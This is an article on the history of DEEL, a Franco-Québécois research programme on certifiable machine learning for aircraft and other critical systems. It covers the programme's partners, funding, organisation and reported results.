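# The DEEL project: founding, partners, funding and phases of a Franco-Québécois programme on dependable machine learning

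## Why DEEL was created and how it began, 2017–2019

DEEL (DEpendable & Explainable Learning) is a research programme on machine learning for critical systems, such as flight control computers, whose failure can kill people or cause serious damage. Research institutes in France and Quebec run it with manufacturers and universities. They want machine learning software that an authority could one day approve for aircraft, spacecraft, trains and cars. IRT Saint Exupéry, the Toulouse institute that launched DEEL, describes it primarily as a joint research team based in Toulouse and Montreal. The programme has two parts, DEEL France and DEEL Québec, each with its own partners, funding and calendar.

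### The certification problem

By 2017 deep neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples, performed well enough to interest makers of critical systems. *DEEL project*, an undated history of the programme by IRT Saint Exupéry, lists autonomous vehicles, predictive maintenance and medical diagnosis as feasible uses. But researchers knew too little about the networks' properties to provide the certification, qualification and some explanation of what the algorithm does that industry needs before it can put a product into general use. The institute gives this gap as the reason for the project.

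Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the safety rules. In a 2020 press kit from IRT Saint Exupéry, Grégory Flandin, the director of the DEEL programme, explained that certification requires a maker to demonstrate to authorities and users that the system is reliable in all its conditions of use. Covering all conditions is difficult for machine-learning software.

An engineer can trace what conventional software does back to a written requirement, but a neural network that finds the runway in pictures from an aircraft's nose camera is built without a written description of what a runway looks like. It learns from thousands of sample pictures, and the result is a set of numbers that no one can read as rules. A high score on test pictures shows that the network usually finds the runway, but not how it will perform with low sun on wet tarmac or at an airport unlike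 any in the samples. DEEL's researchers later built LARD, a public dataset for this task, with more than 17,000 synthetic pictures of runways and over 1,800 annotated pictures from real landings.

In its *2018 Annual Report* (2021), IRT Saint Exupéry contrasted this work with consumer technology. The big technology companies use the same techniques to recommend products and recognise speech, and the institute argued that a wrong recommendation costs them no money. The stakes do differ, although this argument slightly understates the cost of bad recommendations.

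The institute's artificial intelligence (AI) team was already studying adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so slightly that a person sees no change but the network gives a different answer. In a separate project called SYNAPSE, the team trained a network against an opponent that tried to deceive it. The trained network resisted 99.5% of the attacks made on standard benchmarks with DeepFool, a method for computing such alterations. This is a strong score, but it also shows why certification is hard, because it covers only one method of attack and an authority would want to know about the others.

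DEEL's founders divided the problem into four fields. Robustness covers outlying data, changed conditions and deliberate attacks. Explainability concerns the reasons for a model's output. The third field, which the institute calls structural guarantees of certifiability, includes self-assessment of risk and external audit. The fourth is collaborative learning, in which several parties train a model together. Certification also had its own working group from the start. Franck Mamalet, an AI expert at the institute who helped lead the group, recalled in the 2020 press kit that specialists in certification and critical systems met with AI researchers for two days every month.

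### What each institute brought

An *institut de recherche technologique* (IRT) is a French institute in which companies and public laboratories do research together. The state approved the IRTs under its investment programme, the Programme d'investissements d'avenir (PIA). IRT Saint Exupéry, which covers aeronautics, space and embedded systems, dates from 2013, according to *Évaluation de l'Institut de recherche technologique* (2022), a review by Hcéres, the French state's research evaluator. The institute's industrial founders were Airbus, Thales, Safran/Zodiac, Liebherr and Actia. They share its governance with the universities of Toulouse and Bordeaux, the national research centre CNRS and the space agency CNES.

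The institute's work falls between that of a university laboratory and that of a company's development department. In 2018, 153 of its 320 staff were on loan from its partners. These staff take the results with them when they return to their employers, and Hcéres found that this was the main way knowledge reached the companies. The institute could therefore supply DEEL with industrial problems to work on and engineers who knew what a certifiable product requires.

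The institute's links with academia were weak. Some laboratory directors told the Hcéres committee that they found it simpler to contract with companies directly, and that cooperation through the institute paid them less. The institute also had little experience of working abroad. Between January 2015 and June 2018, its only international funding came from two European projects worth €649,000. A programme with Montreal's AI researchers, and soon afterwards with Toulouse's universities, partly filled both gaps, whether or not the founders intended this.

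The Consortium for Research and Innovation in Aerospace in Québec (CRIAQ) is a non-profit body that funds joint research. The Government of Quebec's *L'aérospatiale* (2020) lists it among the intermediaries that the provincial government has designated to bring companies and researchers together. CRIAQ's president, Alain Aubertin, said in Montréal International's *The IRT Saint Exupéry opens outpost in Montréal* (2019) that the consortium knew how to put together complicated research partnerships with many members.

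The AI researchers came through the Institut de valorisation des données (IVADO), a consortium for data science and AI. Université de Montréal, the business school HEC Montréal and the engineering school Polytechnique Montréal founded it in 2016. Montreal suited the French institute because it had one of the world's best-known groups of deep-learning researchers and because, by the Government of Quebec's figures, the metropolitan area carries out 70% of the Canadian aerospace industry's research and development.

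The Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute (ANITI) did not yet exist when DEEL began. The Université Fédérale Toulouse Midi-Pyrénées, which groups the Toulouse region's universities, engineering schools and research bodies, was to lead the institute. ANITI specialises in "hybrid" AI, which combines learning from data with models that can express constraints and reason logically. It gave DEEL access to the public laboratories.

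### The idea and the agreement of 6 March 2018

In its project history, IRT Saint Exupéry dates the emergence of DEEL to September 2017 and says that CRIAQ and IVADO joined in early 2018. In its 2020 press kit, however, the institute wrote that the programme began in 2018 out of a shared desire among its industrial and academic partners. Geneviève Fioraso, then its president, credited the institute's teams together "with their Quebec partners". Mila, the Montreal machine learning institute, also described DEEL as "initiated jointly".

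Most of this is consistent with Toulouse having the idea in the autumn of 2017 and the Quebec partners helping to turn it into a programme the following year. The press kit's claim that the project was a Franco-Canadian collaboration from the outset is less consistent with that account. The institutes may already have been in contact in 2017, but there is no sign of this in the project history.

None of these accounts credits a particular person with the idea. Flandin is the obvious candidate because he headed the institute's competence centre for intelligent systems and data, which produced DEEL and three other new projects in 2018, and later directed the programme. His published account describes the programme's purpose, which was to help industrial partners better understand intelligent systems so that they could develop critical ones safely. Guillaume Gaudron, who became director of the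 institute's Montreal centre, recalled only that the project took shape quickly between Toulouse and Quebec.

The first formal step came during an official visit to France by Philippe Couillard, the Premier of Quebec. On the first day, 5 March 2018, he discussed AI with President Emmanuel Macron, according to the Government of Quebec's *Mission du premier ministre en France* (2018). The next day, Tom Enders, the head of Airbus, received him in Toulouse. At the time, the trade magazine Le Moci reported, Airbus was taking control of the C Series, the airliner programme of Quebec's Bombardier, which the provincial government had rescued in 2015 with 1.3 billion dollars.

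IRT Saint Exupéry, CRIAQ and IVADO signed their agreement in Toulouse that day. The agreement's title presented AI as the first axis of a Franco-Quebec scientific cooperation. According to ANITI (2023), Delphine Gény-Stephann, a secretary of state at the French economy ministry, and Jean-Luc Moudenc, the mayor of Toulouse, attended alongside Couillard and the heads of the three institutes.

Also on 6 March, the aerospace clusters Aerospace Valley and Aéro Montréal signed an agreement on defence and drones, as the European Cluster Collaboration Platform's *Signature of a collaboration agreement between Aerospace Valley and Aéro Montréal* (2018) records. The next day, French and Quebec organisations signed 21 more partnerships in Paris. IVADO signed two of them, both for research collaboration and exchanges of professors and students. On 8 March, the two heads of government endorsed joint roadmaps,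 including one on AI, according to the French government (2018).

The agreement was to last five years and covered aeronautics, space and embedded systems. Contrôles Essais Mesures' *IRT Saint Exupéry (Toulouse), Criaq and Institut de valorisation des données (Montréal)*, a report in the French trade press, gives the main terms:

- The parties would set up annual or multi-year work programmes, the first of them centred on AI, with projects that joined companies and universities in both countries.
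- They would exchange research staff, both young and experienced, from universities and from industry.
- They would carry out strategic studies together and hold joint courses, seminars and conferences.

These terms set a framework for cooperation, but the research programmes still had to be defined, with help from the companies and public bodies behind the initiative. Contrôles Essais Mesures reported no budget and did not mention DEEL by name. It took more than six months for work to begin in France and more than fourteen months in Quebec.

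Contrôles Essais Mesures counted those backers as four manufacturers from the aeronautics, space and automotive industries and two public bodies. Neither it nor the institutes' later accounts of the signing name them. The best clue is a press release about DEEL's members joining the ANITI project, *Séduits par le projet Aniti, les industriels s'engagent* (Université Fédérale Toulouse Midi-Pyrénées, 2019), published eleven months after the signing. It lists Airbus, Airbus DS, Thales Avionics, Thales Alenia Space, Continental and Renault, which belong to four groups (Airbus, Thales, Continental and Renault) and cover the same three industries.

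The public bodies may have included the space agency CNES, which ActuIA, a French news site on AI, later listed among the French partners. Université Paul Sabatier in Toulouse is another possibility, since the institute counts it among the project's main scientific players from the beginning. All of this is inferred from later lists, and the six backers of March 2018 may have been different.

### The French start and the move into ANITI

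DEEL began in France on 28 September 2018, the day after IRT Saint Exupéry inaugurated its new technology platforms. On 11 October, the institute hosted the annual forum of the IRTs before more than 400 people. IRT Saint Exupéry's *Forum IRT 2018 Visite ministre* (2018) describes how Flandin presented DEEL there with Gilles Savard of IVADO and Denis Faubert, then head of CRIAQ, as a project for certifying AI in aeronautics. Gilbert Casamatta, then the institute's president, conceded at the forum that the IRTs still had work to do with their academic partners. He wanted to involve them in longer, five-year roadmaps and in steering the science.

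In 2018 President Macron announced a small number of interdisciplinary AI institutes, known as 3IA, and Toulouse competed for one with its ANITI project. The Agence nationale de la recherche, the French research funding agency, had preselected the bid but not yet chosen the winners when the federal university and IRT Saint Exupéry signed a partnership agreement on 10 February 2019. They made it public on 18 February, the same day IRT Saint Exupéry announced its Montreal branch.

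The agreement helped both sides. Université Fédérale Toulouse Midi-Pyrénées presented it as proof that major transport companies were committing themselves to ANITI, which was useful evidence for ANITI's candidacy. At the time, ANITI brought together more than 200 researchers from 33 laboratories. Its research programme was to reinforce the work DEEL had begun, with the goal of better certifying the AI in autonomous vehicles.

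On 24 April 2019 ANITI became one of the four 3IA institutes, alongside those in Grenoble, Nice and Paris. Its funding was €80 million over four years, according to the press kit from IRT Saint Exupéry. In the same press kit, Fioraso said that DEEL had helped ANITI qualify for selection, and Philippe Raimbault, the president of the federal university, agreed that it had played an important part. Both were speaking at the signing of a partnership over DEEL, so they were likely to be generous about its role, and neither explained how the selectors had weighed it. Their claim is still plausible, because by early 2019 DEEL was a running project with industrial partners and an international component.

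The Hcéres committee, which reviewed the institute in its 2018–2019 round, considered the connection essential and urged IRT Saint Exupéry to form a specific strategic and operational alliance with ANITI. The two did so in stages. In its project history, the institute describes DEEL as an integral part of ANITI from the selection in April 2019, but it announced the official transfer only on 17 December 2020, under a partnership that followed up on a 2019 agreement. DEEL then joined ANITI's programme on certifiable AI, one of three such programmes. The other two covered acceptable and explainable AI. Flandin ran the certifiable AI programme's operations while remaining director of DEEL and head of AI for critical systems at IRT Saint Exupéry.

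## The French first phase, 2018–2023: partners, money and organisation

### The French partners

IRT Saint Exupéry counts 27 partners in DEEL's first phase, 15 of them from industry. The total also covers Quebec, since a slide by IRT Saint Exupéry (2021) has the same number under the heading "DEEL France - DEEL Québec". IRT Saint Exupéry does not name the partners, so the names of the French ones have to come from other documents.

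When Université Fédérale Toulouse Midi-Pyrénées announced in February 2019 that DEEL's members were joining ANITI, it named six companies from the Airbus, Thales, Continental and Renault groups. ActuIA's later list leaves out Renault and adds CNES. Both gave these names as examples, so a company missing from the lists may still have been a member.

In March 2021, DEEL's working group on certification published a white paper, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021). It gives each contributor's employer and lists the project's core team, the researchers and engineers who worked on DEEL together at one site.

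| Organisation | February 2019 list | ActuIA | Core team | Certification group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Airbus DS (defence and space division) | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Thales (including Thales Alenia Space) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continental | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Renault | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Scalian (engineering consultancy) | – | – | Yes | Yes |
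| Apsys (Airbus's risk analysis subsidiary) | – | – | – | Yes |
| Safran | – | – | – | Yes |
| SNCF (national railway) | – | – | – | Yes |
| CNES | – | Yes | – | – |
| DGA (defence procurement agency) | – | – | – | Yes |
| ONERA (aerospace research agency) | – | – | – | Yes |

The academic partners were three Toulouse laboratories: the mathematics institute IMT, the computer science laboratory IRIT, and the automation and computing systems laboratory LAAS. IMT and IRIT each had two researchers in the core team. Delseny and colleagues also call LAAS a partner laboratory, although the only LAAS researcher they credit was an outside speaker.

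The engine maker Safran took part in DEEL's work on certification, but there is no confirmation that it was a funding partner. Two of its employees helped write the white paper, two more occasionally attended the certification group's meetings, and another reviewed the text. But neither list of DEEL's members includes Safran, and it had nobody in the core team. As a founder of IRT Saint Exupéry, it could have sent experts to the group without paying into DEEL. Apsys, SNCF, DGA and ONERA also took part in the certification work, and there is no confirmation that they were funding partners either.

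A rough count slightly supports including Safran among the partners. These documents mention ten French companies, counting Safran and treating subsidiaries as separate companies. Thales Canada, CAE, Bombardier and Bell bring the total to 14, and CS GROUP, a software company that announced it had joined them, would be the fifteenth. That matches the institute's total, but counting subsidiaries differently would give another number.

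People may also associate Safran with DEEL because of Confiance.ai, a separate French programme on trustworthy AI. It began in January 2021 with a budget of €45 million over four years, according to ActuIA. SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* states that SystemX, the IRT for digital engineering, led it until 2024. A French government list (2021) includes Safran among the 13 founding partners, along with Airbus, Renault, Thales and IRT Saint Exupéry, which makes the two programmes easy to confuse.

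DEEL did research on the learning methods themselves, while Confiance.ai built a platform of software tools for companies' engineering departments. Safran installed the platform's first version on one of its own servers. In September 2022, ANITI and Confiance.ai agreed to develop ANITI's findings on certifiable and hybrid AI further on industrial cases, so some of DEEL's results may have reached Confiance.ai that way.

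### How large the budget was

The published figures for DEEL's budget differ by a factor of two, partly because they are in two currencies and do not all cover the same thing. The table converts the Canadian sums at the September 2020 rate of about C$1.56 to the euro.

| Source | Sum | What it covers | In euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Université Fédérale Toulouse Midi-Pyrénées and IRT Saint Exupéry | €30 million | Both halves, five years | €30 million |
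| CS GROUP | C$40 million | "internationally" | €25.6 million |
| CS GROUP | C$7.5 million | Quebec | €4.8 million |
| ActuIA | More than €15 million | DEEL, five years | More than €15 million |

The word "internationally" could refer to the whole programme or only to what the partners spent outside Quebec. If the C$40 million covers the whole programme, DEEL cost about €26 million, which is €4 million less than the institute's figure. If it covers only spending outside Quebec, adding Quebec's C$7.5 million gives €30.4 million, almost exactly the institute's total. The second reading fits better, but the match could be a coincidence, since all these sums are round numbers.

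ActuIA's figure of "more than €15 million" is harder to explain. It does not strictly contradict €30 million, but it would be an odd way to describe a budget of that size. It might cover only one kind of funding, such as the state's contribution or the companies', but ActuIA does not break the figure down.

The best estimate for the French half is therefore about €25 million, or €5 million a year. IRT Saint Exupéry's budget was €39 million in 2022, according to its *Rapport d'activité* for that year. DEEL France's annual funding equalled about an eighth of that, although some of the project's money may have come through other bodies.

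### How state and industry shared the cost

When the Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR) invited bids for the first IRTs, it limited the state's share to half of an institute's spending over each period of three accounting years (*Règlement relatif aux modalités d'attribution des aides*, 2010). That share includes the grant from the PIA investment programme, money from public research bodies and state research scholarships. It excludes tax credits, so the real public contribution can exceed half. Companies must also provide at least 30% of what the institute invests, for example in equipment.

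The 50% limit applies to the institute's accounts as a whole, so a single project can exceed it. *Évaluation économétrique de l'impact des Instituts de Recherche Technologique* (Eparvier, Fichet de Clairfontaine and colleagues, 2020), an evaluation for the French government, explains that the state grants its money project by project, largely because of European rules on state aid. Most research projects combine PIA money with contributions from partners, but the PIA fully funds a few projects in basic research. The partners themselves receive no PIA money.

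According to IRT Saint Exupéry's *Accelerate science, technology research & transfers to industry* (2023), the state funds projects in proportion to what industry contributes. A company that paid into DEEL would therefore attract state money too, and share in research that cost far more than it had paid.

None of these sources gives the actual split of DEEL's funding. If DEEL France followed the general rule, the state paid up to about €12.5 million of the estimated €25 million. Delseny and colleagues thank the institute's industrial and academic members for money and expertise, and the state for its support under the PIA. They also mention a smaller funder, the aeronautics and space research network RTRA STAe.

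The state could afford its share. Eparvier and colleagues report that by the end of 2019 it had committed €123 million to IRT Saint Exupéry, the second-largest sum among the eight IRTs. The companies' share was less secure because the pandemic stopped most air traffic in 2020, midway through DEEL's first phase, but the project continued. In the preface to IRT Saint Exupéry's *Rapport d'activité 2021*, Claude Girard of the government's investment secretariat thanked the founding members for their commitment during the crisis.

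### A single team in Toulouse

DEEL took its working model from the big technology companies, which publish research, release code openly and quickly turn results into products. To work this way, IRT Saint Exupéry put researchers, data scientists and engineers from several companies in the same place.

The white paper lists a core team of 20 people. Ten came from companies (three of them from Renault), six from the institute and four from public laboratories.

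Many of the company engineers at an IRT are seconded, meaning that their employers lend them to the institute for a project. The ANR rules encourage this because they normally limit spending on subcontractors to 20% of a research programme's running costs, but do not count seconded staff as subcontractors if those staff work under the institute's authority.

In 2022, 139 of IRT Saint Exupéry's 359 staff (39%) were seconded, about the same share as in 2021, when 131 of 348 were. Across all the IRTs, 47% of staff were seconded at the end of 2018, according to Eparvier and colleagues.

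Sources differ on how many people worked on DEEL. In March 2021 the white paper put the team at 60 people and the institute's slide put it at 75, both including Quebec. Magali Vaissière, then the institute's president, told ActuIA in 2022 that there were more than a hundred researchers, doctoral students and engineers. The institute has since written of an "ecosystem" of over 150. The programme probably grew, but "ecosystem" is a looser category than "team", so the last figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

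Results went to the companies throughout the project, so they did not have to wait for a final report. DEEL also had several ways of reaching people outside the team:

- Researchers from both countries presented their work at monthly online meetings.
- The annual MobiliT.AI conference was open to the public. Some 350 people from France and Quebec attended the online edition of 2021, according to ANITI (2022).
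- DEEL staff taught on a specialised master's degree in AI and business, which started in October 2021 at the aerospace engineering school ISAE-SUPAERO.

### ANITI's role and the choice of topics

ANITI gave DEEL a second source of state money. The paper on LARD, DEEL's runway dataset, acknowledges a PIA grant to ANITI and, separately, the support of DEEL. The share of ANITI's €80 million that went to this kind of work is not public.

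The €30 million budget predates ANITI's funding. The federal university published the figure in February 2019, two months before ANITI won its place among the 3IA institutes, and IRT Saint Exupéry was still using it in 2021. Either the total leaves out ANITI's money, or that money replaced some of what the partners had planned to pay.

Staffing changed more gradually. Toulouse's laboratories had been part of DEEL from the start, so ANITI strengthened an existing link. The federal university promised an international team of researchers, doctoral students and engineers to work on hybrid AI for transport. By 2021, IRT Saint Exupéry was describing DEEL in France as a project it ran jointly with ANITI. The institute did not say how many of DEEL's staff ANITI employed.

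Industry had more influence than academia over what to study. The institute's projects start from industrial needs, and academics contribute the more fundamental research. Eparvier and colleagues note that the IRTs' statutes give companies a majority on their boards, although the founders of each institute are split almost evenly between industry and academia. IRT Saint Exupéry says that within DEEL it protected the researchers' work while encouraging them to take up "scientific challenges" inspired by industry. Researchers therefore had some freedom in how they approached the problems that companies supplied. The institute does not describe a formal procedure for settling disagreements.

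DEEL's founders had planned to cover four fields, but IRT Saint Exupéry now lists five themes: explainability, bias, uncertainty, detection of data unlike the training data, and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error). Collaborative learning, one of the original four, is no longer listed.

### Two examples of joint work

The white paper on certification had 28 contributors from 11 organisations. Only four were from IRT Saint Exupéry. The defence agency DGA had the most, with six.

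The group's members first had to understand one another. Aircraft, railway and car makers certify software under different standards, none of which was written with machine learning in mind. Members of the core team joined the meetings, so mathematicians could hear directly from certification specialists what an authority would ask for. Delseny and colleagues considered this closeness to a research team unusual among similar initiatives.

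From these discussions the group drew seven challenges, and separate subgroups wrote them up:

- estimating the probability of errors
- resilience when something fails
- specifying what the system should do
- the quality and representativeness of data
- explainability
- robustness
- verification

The group completed the paper's first version in June 2020 and a much-revised second version in February 2021. The paper's reviewers included Guillaume Soudain of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU. The reviewers took no responsibility for the content, so his review did not amount to EASA's approval. The paper covers only systems that finish learning from labelled examples before they enter service, and it leaves out cybersecurity.

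*LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) came two years later. Seven people wrote it: three from Airbus, two from ONERA, one from Scalian and one from IRT Saint Exupéry. Adrien Gauffriau of Airbus and Claire Pagetti of ONERA had contributed to the white paper, and Mélanie Ducoffe of Airbus had been in DEEL's core team.

The dataset addresses two of the white paper's challenges, specification and data. Its makers first defined the task in writing. They limited six quantities that describe an aircraft's position and orientation during landing, and kept the aircraft between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point on the runway. Then they generated pictures within those limits using Google Earth Studio, which renders views from satellite imagery. Someone had to mark the four corners of each runway only once, and software then calculated where they appeared in every picture.

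Airbus's engineers helped to build the open LARD dataset, but the company did not open its own data. Airbus had already demonstrated vision-based landing in its own research, but Ducoffe and colleagues note that neither the networks nor the training data from such company projects were public. For real landings, they used videos from the web, with permission, and labelled 103 pictures by hand.

The first version covered only daylight, good weather and fully visible runways, so it could not show how well a network would perform in fog or rain. The collection of real pictures has since grown to more than 1,800, and *LARD 2.0* (2026) extends the task to airports with several runways.

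### Reported results, 2018–2023

IRT Saint Exupéry, which leads the programme, reports that the first phase produced over 80 publications, eight software libraries (six of them open source) and more than 100 deliveries to industrial partners. No outside body appears to have checked these totals.

DEEL had a good academic record for a project run largely to meet industrial needs. About 30% of its publications appeared in journals or conferences rated A or A*, the two top ratings. In 2022 it had nine papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, up from five the year before. One of the nine came from the institute's Canadian branch. Three other papers won best-paper awards at specialised conferences that year.

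The libraries are also open to inspection, or most of them are. In its 2022 report, IRT Saint Exupéry names six:

| Library | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Xplique | Explaining what a neural network does |
| DEEL-LIP | Building networks with proven robustness |
| Influenciae | Finding the training examples that most affect a model |
| Oodeel | Detecting data unlike the training data |
| PUNCC | Measuring how uncertain a prediction is |
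| FairSense | Measuring fairness |

An undated project page by IRT Saint Exupéry counts only five open-source libraries, leaving out FairSense, and adds LARD as an open dataset.

The 100 deliveries matter most for DEEL's purpose but are the hardest to assess. The institute does not explain what counts as a delivery, which could be anything from a short report to working software. It also does not say how many the companies later used in a product.

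## The Quebec first phase, 2019–2025: partners, money and organisation

DEEL Québec had about a fifth of the French half's estimated budget. It also started later, although its partners disagree about when.

### The start date

IRT Saint Exupéry dates the start in Quebec to 15 May 2019. But in a 2022 joint press release, *AI and critical systems in aerospace, transport and mobility*, the institute and its partners wrote that the Quebec side had been working since 2020. The Institute Intelligence and Data (IID), Université Laval's AI institute, also gives 2020.

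IRT Saint Exupéry does not explain what happened on 15 May 2019. The later milestones are clearer:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2019 | The Quebec government authorises a grant to CRIAQ for DEEL |
| 31 January 2020 | A federal research grant to DEEL Québec's scientific lead begins |
| 14 September 2020 | The partners launch DEEL Québec publicly |

Most likely, IRT Saint Exupéry counted from an agreement or first meeting, while the Quebec partners counted from the arrival of public money. The project did exist before the money arrived. *Décret 1275-2019*, published in the Gazette officielle du Québec (2020), already described CRIAQ as the organisation in charge of DEEL. The federal grant number that DEEL's researchers cite ends in 18, probably the year of the application.

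Early 2020 is therefore the better date for the start of funded research. ULaval Nouvelles, Université Laval's news site, dates the launch to 14 September 2020, but the federal grant had already been running for seven months by then. The September launch was a press event on the sidelines of CRIAQ's annual general meeting, according to the IID's *AI at the heart of aircraft* (2020).

### Who ran the programme

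CRIAQ led DEEL Québec and received the provincial grant. Université Laval, in Quebec City, was the host university, and its IID coordinated the science. IVADO was a collaborator.

The partners' descriptions of this arrangement changed over time. In March 2021, Delseny and colleagues named IVADO, CRIAQ, IRT Saint Exupéry and ANITI as DEEL's operators, but not the IID. The joint press release of January 2022 named the IID and CRIAQ as co-leaders in Quebec. In its *Rapport biennal 2023-2025* (2026), the IID states that it managed the project entirely. CRIAQ still handled the province's money, so the IID probably means that it managed the research.

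Université Laval inaugurated the IID in January 2020, the month the federal grant began, to bring together AI researchers in the Quebec City region. The institute now has more than 100 member researchers and about ten research professionals who supervise its projects. DEEL was a big commitment for the IID, which reports C$6.7 million for the project, equal to almost a third of the C$22 million in research and innovation funding it counts since 2020.

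DEEL's core team in Toulouse worked at one site, while the Quebec researchers came from five universities in two cities: Laval, McGill, Université de Montréal, Polytechnique Montréal and Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM). This also required some coordination within the universities. *Explainable prediction of Qcodes for NOTAMs using column generation* (2022), a paper with DEEL funding, thanks Giuliano Antoniol for coordinating between the project and Polytechnique Montréal.

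The plan was for about 20 research teams. A "team" seems to have meant one professor and their group, since ULaval Nouvelles counted six teams at Laval and named six professors. In its award citation *Dr. François Laviolette*, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association (CAIAC) later put the total at "more than a dozen researchers" from the five universities. Either some of the planned teams never joined or the association was counting loosely.

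### The four companies and CS GROUP

The industrial partners were Thales Canada, the flight simulator maker CAE, the aircraft maker Bombardier and the helicopter maker Bell Textron Canada. The government's announcement of September 2020, the IID's final figures and the researchers' acknowledgements all list these four firms. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) and *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) both acknowledge them under the same grant number.

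CS GROUP's role is less clear. When it announced that it had joined, it said it would work with the other four on industrial proofs of concept for certifiable algorithms. It also thanked CRIAQ and IVADO, of which it was already a member. But the government, the two papers and the IID did not name CS GROUP among the partners.

CS GROUP may have contributed to particular projects without paying into the programme, or it may have announced a role and then done little. Either possibility weakens the case for counting it as the fifteenth industrial partner in IRT Saint Exupéry's total.

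Thales's contribution is the easiest to see in the research. The 2022 paper concerns NOTAMs, the notices that warn pilots of hazards such as a closed runway, and the standard codes that classify them. The researchers needed Thales's approval to release the data they used. Freddy Lécué of Thales co-wrote the paper and had also commented on an early draft of a review of certification methods by researchers at Polytechnique Montréal and Laval.

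### François Laviolette

*DEEL*, the IID's closing account of the first phase, traces the whole Franco-Quebec consortium to a "visionary initiative" by François Laviolette, a computer science professor at Université Laval. CAIAC likewise called DEEL "his" research programme when it gave him a posthumous lifetime achievement award in 2022. IRT Saint Exupéry's accounts, however, do not credit DEEL to any one person.

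In its report on that award, *L'Association pour l'intelligence artificielle au Canada remet à titre posthume un prix*, the IID credits Laviolette more narrowly with setting up the Quebec component. This fits better with IRT Saint Exupéry's statement that DEEL emerged in September 2017, before the Quebec partners joined. Laviolette may have been in touch with Toulouse by then, but none of these tributes gives a date for his first involvement.

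He was DEEL Québec's scientific lead and the named recipient of a federal grant that almost certainly funded it. He had trained as a mathematician, joined Laval in 2002 and helped found the IID. One of his best-known papers, from 2016, was about domain adaptation, which means getting a model to work on data that differs from its training data. This is close to DEEL's robustness problem.

At the launch, Laviolette told ULaval Nouvelles that he wanted to be able to certify beyond all doubt that an AI system would do what it should in the setting it was built for. He planned to bring together AI researchers and software engineers to find out whether certification methods for conventional software could work for machine learning. Privacy was also one of his aims.

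*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (2021), the review that Lécué read in draft, was an early product of this plan, and Laviolette co-wrote it. The researchers examined more than 200 papers published between 2015 and September 2020, and at least two researchers checked each paper. They found some support for his approach. For example, aviation software standards require tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, and other researchers had already adapted this test to neural networks.

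But the review also showed that the field was far from certification beyond all doubt. Only robustness had mathematics rigorous enough to give strong guarantees. Methods for detecting unfamiliar data, measuring uncertainty and explaining decisions had no comparable guarantees.

Few researchers in the field were working on realistic problems, either. Only about a fifth of the datasets came from areas such as aviation and driving, and about 32% of the papers were collaborations between universities and companies. The reviewers concluded that, in the short term, adapting methods to one company's constraints at a time was more realistic than seeking a uniform safety standard, and they recommended partnerships like DEEL for this purpose. They had an interest in recommending such partnerships, but the shortage of industrial data in the literature supports their argument.

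Laviolette, who had cancer, died on 26 December 2021 at the age of 59, as ULaval Nouvelles reported in *François Laviolette, un grand bâtisseur en intelligence artificielle, nous a quittés* (2022). This was 15 months after the public launch. The partners' accounts do not identify the scientific lead who succeeded him.

Christian Gagné is the most likely successor. He was one of the six Laval professors in the project from the start, and he spoke for the IID when the French and Quebec partners announced a new agreement on 13 January 2022. However, he was also the IID's director, so he would probably have spoken at that event anyway.

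### Where the money came from

In September 2020 the Quebec government announced nearly C$2.9 million over five years, as part of a C$7.5 million package for DEEL Québec. The maximum was C$2,879,977, according to the Gazette officielle du Québec. The government scheduled 35% of this for the last year, 2023–2024, and between 15% and 20% for each of the other years.

The federal money came from the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada (NSERC). Its public grant record, *Collaborative Research and Development Grants*, shows C$2,437,790 for Laviolette at Université Laval. The record does not mention DEEL, but the recipient, dates and type of grant match.

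The IID's final total is C$6.7 million, which it attributes to the four companies, the Quebec economy ministry (through CRIAQ) and NSERC. It does not break the sum down. If both governments paid in full, the companies' share can be worked out by subtraction:

| Contributor | Under the C$7.5 million plan | Under the C$6.7 million final total |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec government | C$2.88 million | C$2.88 million |
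| NSERC | C$2.44 million | C$2.44 million |
| Companies and any others | C$2.18 million | C$1.38 million |
| Public share | 71% | 79% |

The partners do not explain the difference of C$0.8 million. The companies may have paid less than planned, which is plausible because Pierre Fitzgibbon, Quebec's economy minister, acknowledged at the launch that the aerospace industry was going through a difficult period. The first figure may also have included contributions in kind, such as staff time and data, that the second excluded. Other possibilities are that the province paid less than its maximum or that the original package included a contributor that the IID left out.

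Governments paid for most of DEEL Québec, whichever total is used. French rules limit the state's share to half of an IRT's overall spending, so companies probably paid a smaller share in Quebec than in France. The comparison is rough because the split for DEEL France is not public and the Quebec figures may omit contributions in kind.

The project also outlasted its planned provincial funding. The last provincial instalment was for the financial year ending in March 2024, but DEEL Québec closed in December 2025. The final 21 months must therefore have depended on federal money, company money or unspent provincial funds. NSERC changed the end date of its federal grant to 30 January 2026, six years after the grant began.

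### The Montreal branch and Mila

IRT Saint Exupéry also set up its own branch in Montreal, which it announced on 18 February 2019 and opened that June under Guillaume Gaudron. According to the Government of Quebec in *Semaine internationale de l'aérospatiale*, the planned site was the O Mile-Ex complex, in the neighbourhood where many of the city's AI organisations are based.

The branch had two names, IRT Saint Exupéry Canada and Centre de Recherche Aéro-Numérique (CRAN). It was separate from DEEL Québec, whose provincial grant went to CRIAQ. The branch was meant to give the institute's members access to Montreal's researchers and to start more Franco-Quebec projects. Planned work included cybersecurity and 5G as well as AI. The April 2019 press release on the opening, *The IRT Saint Exupéry opens outpost in Montréal*, promised that a hundred experts would work there within five years.

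In 2020, about a year after opening, the branch formed a partnership with Mila, which already had researchers in DEEL. The partnership gave the branch access to a shared workspace on Mila's premises, intended to reproduce the single-site model used in Toulouse. The two organisations also wanted to apply their work to medical devices and the environment, beyond DEEL's original focus on transport.

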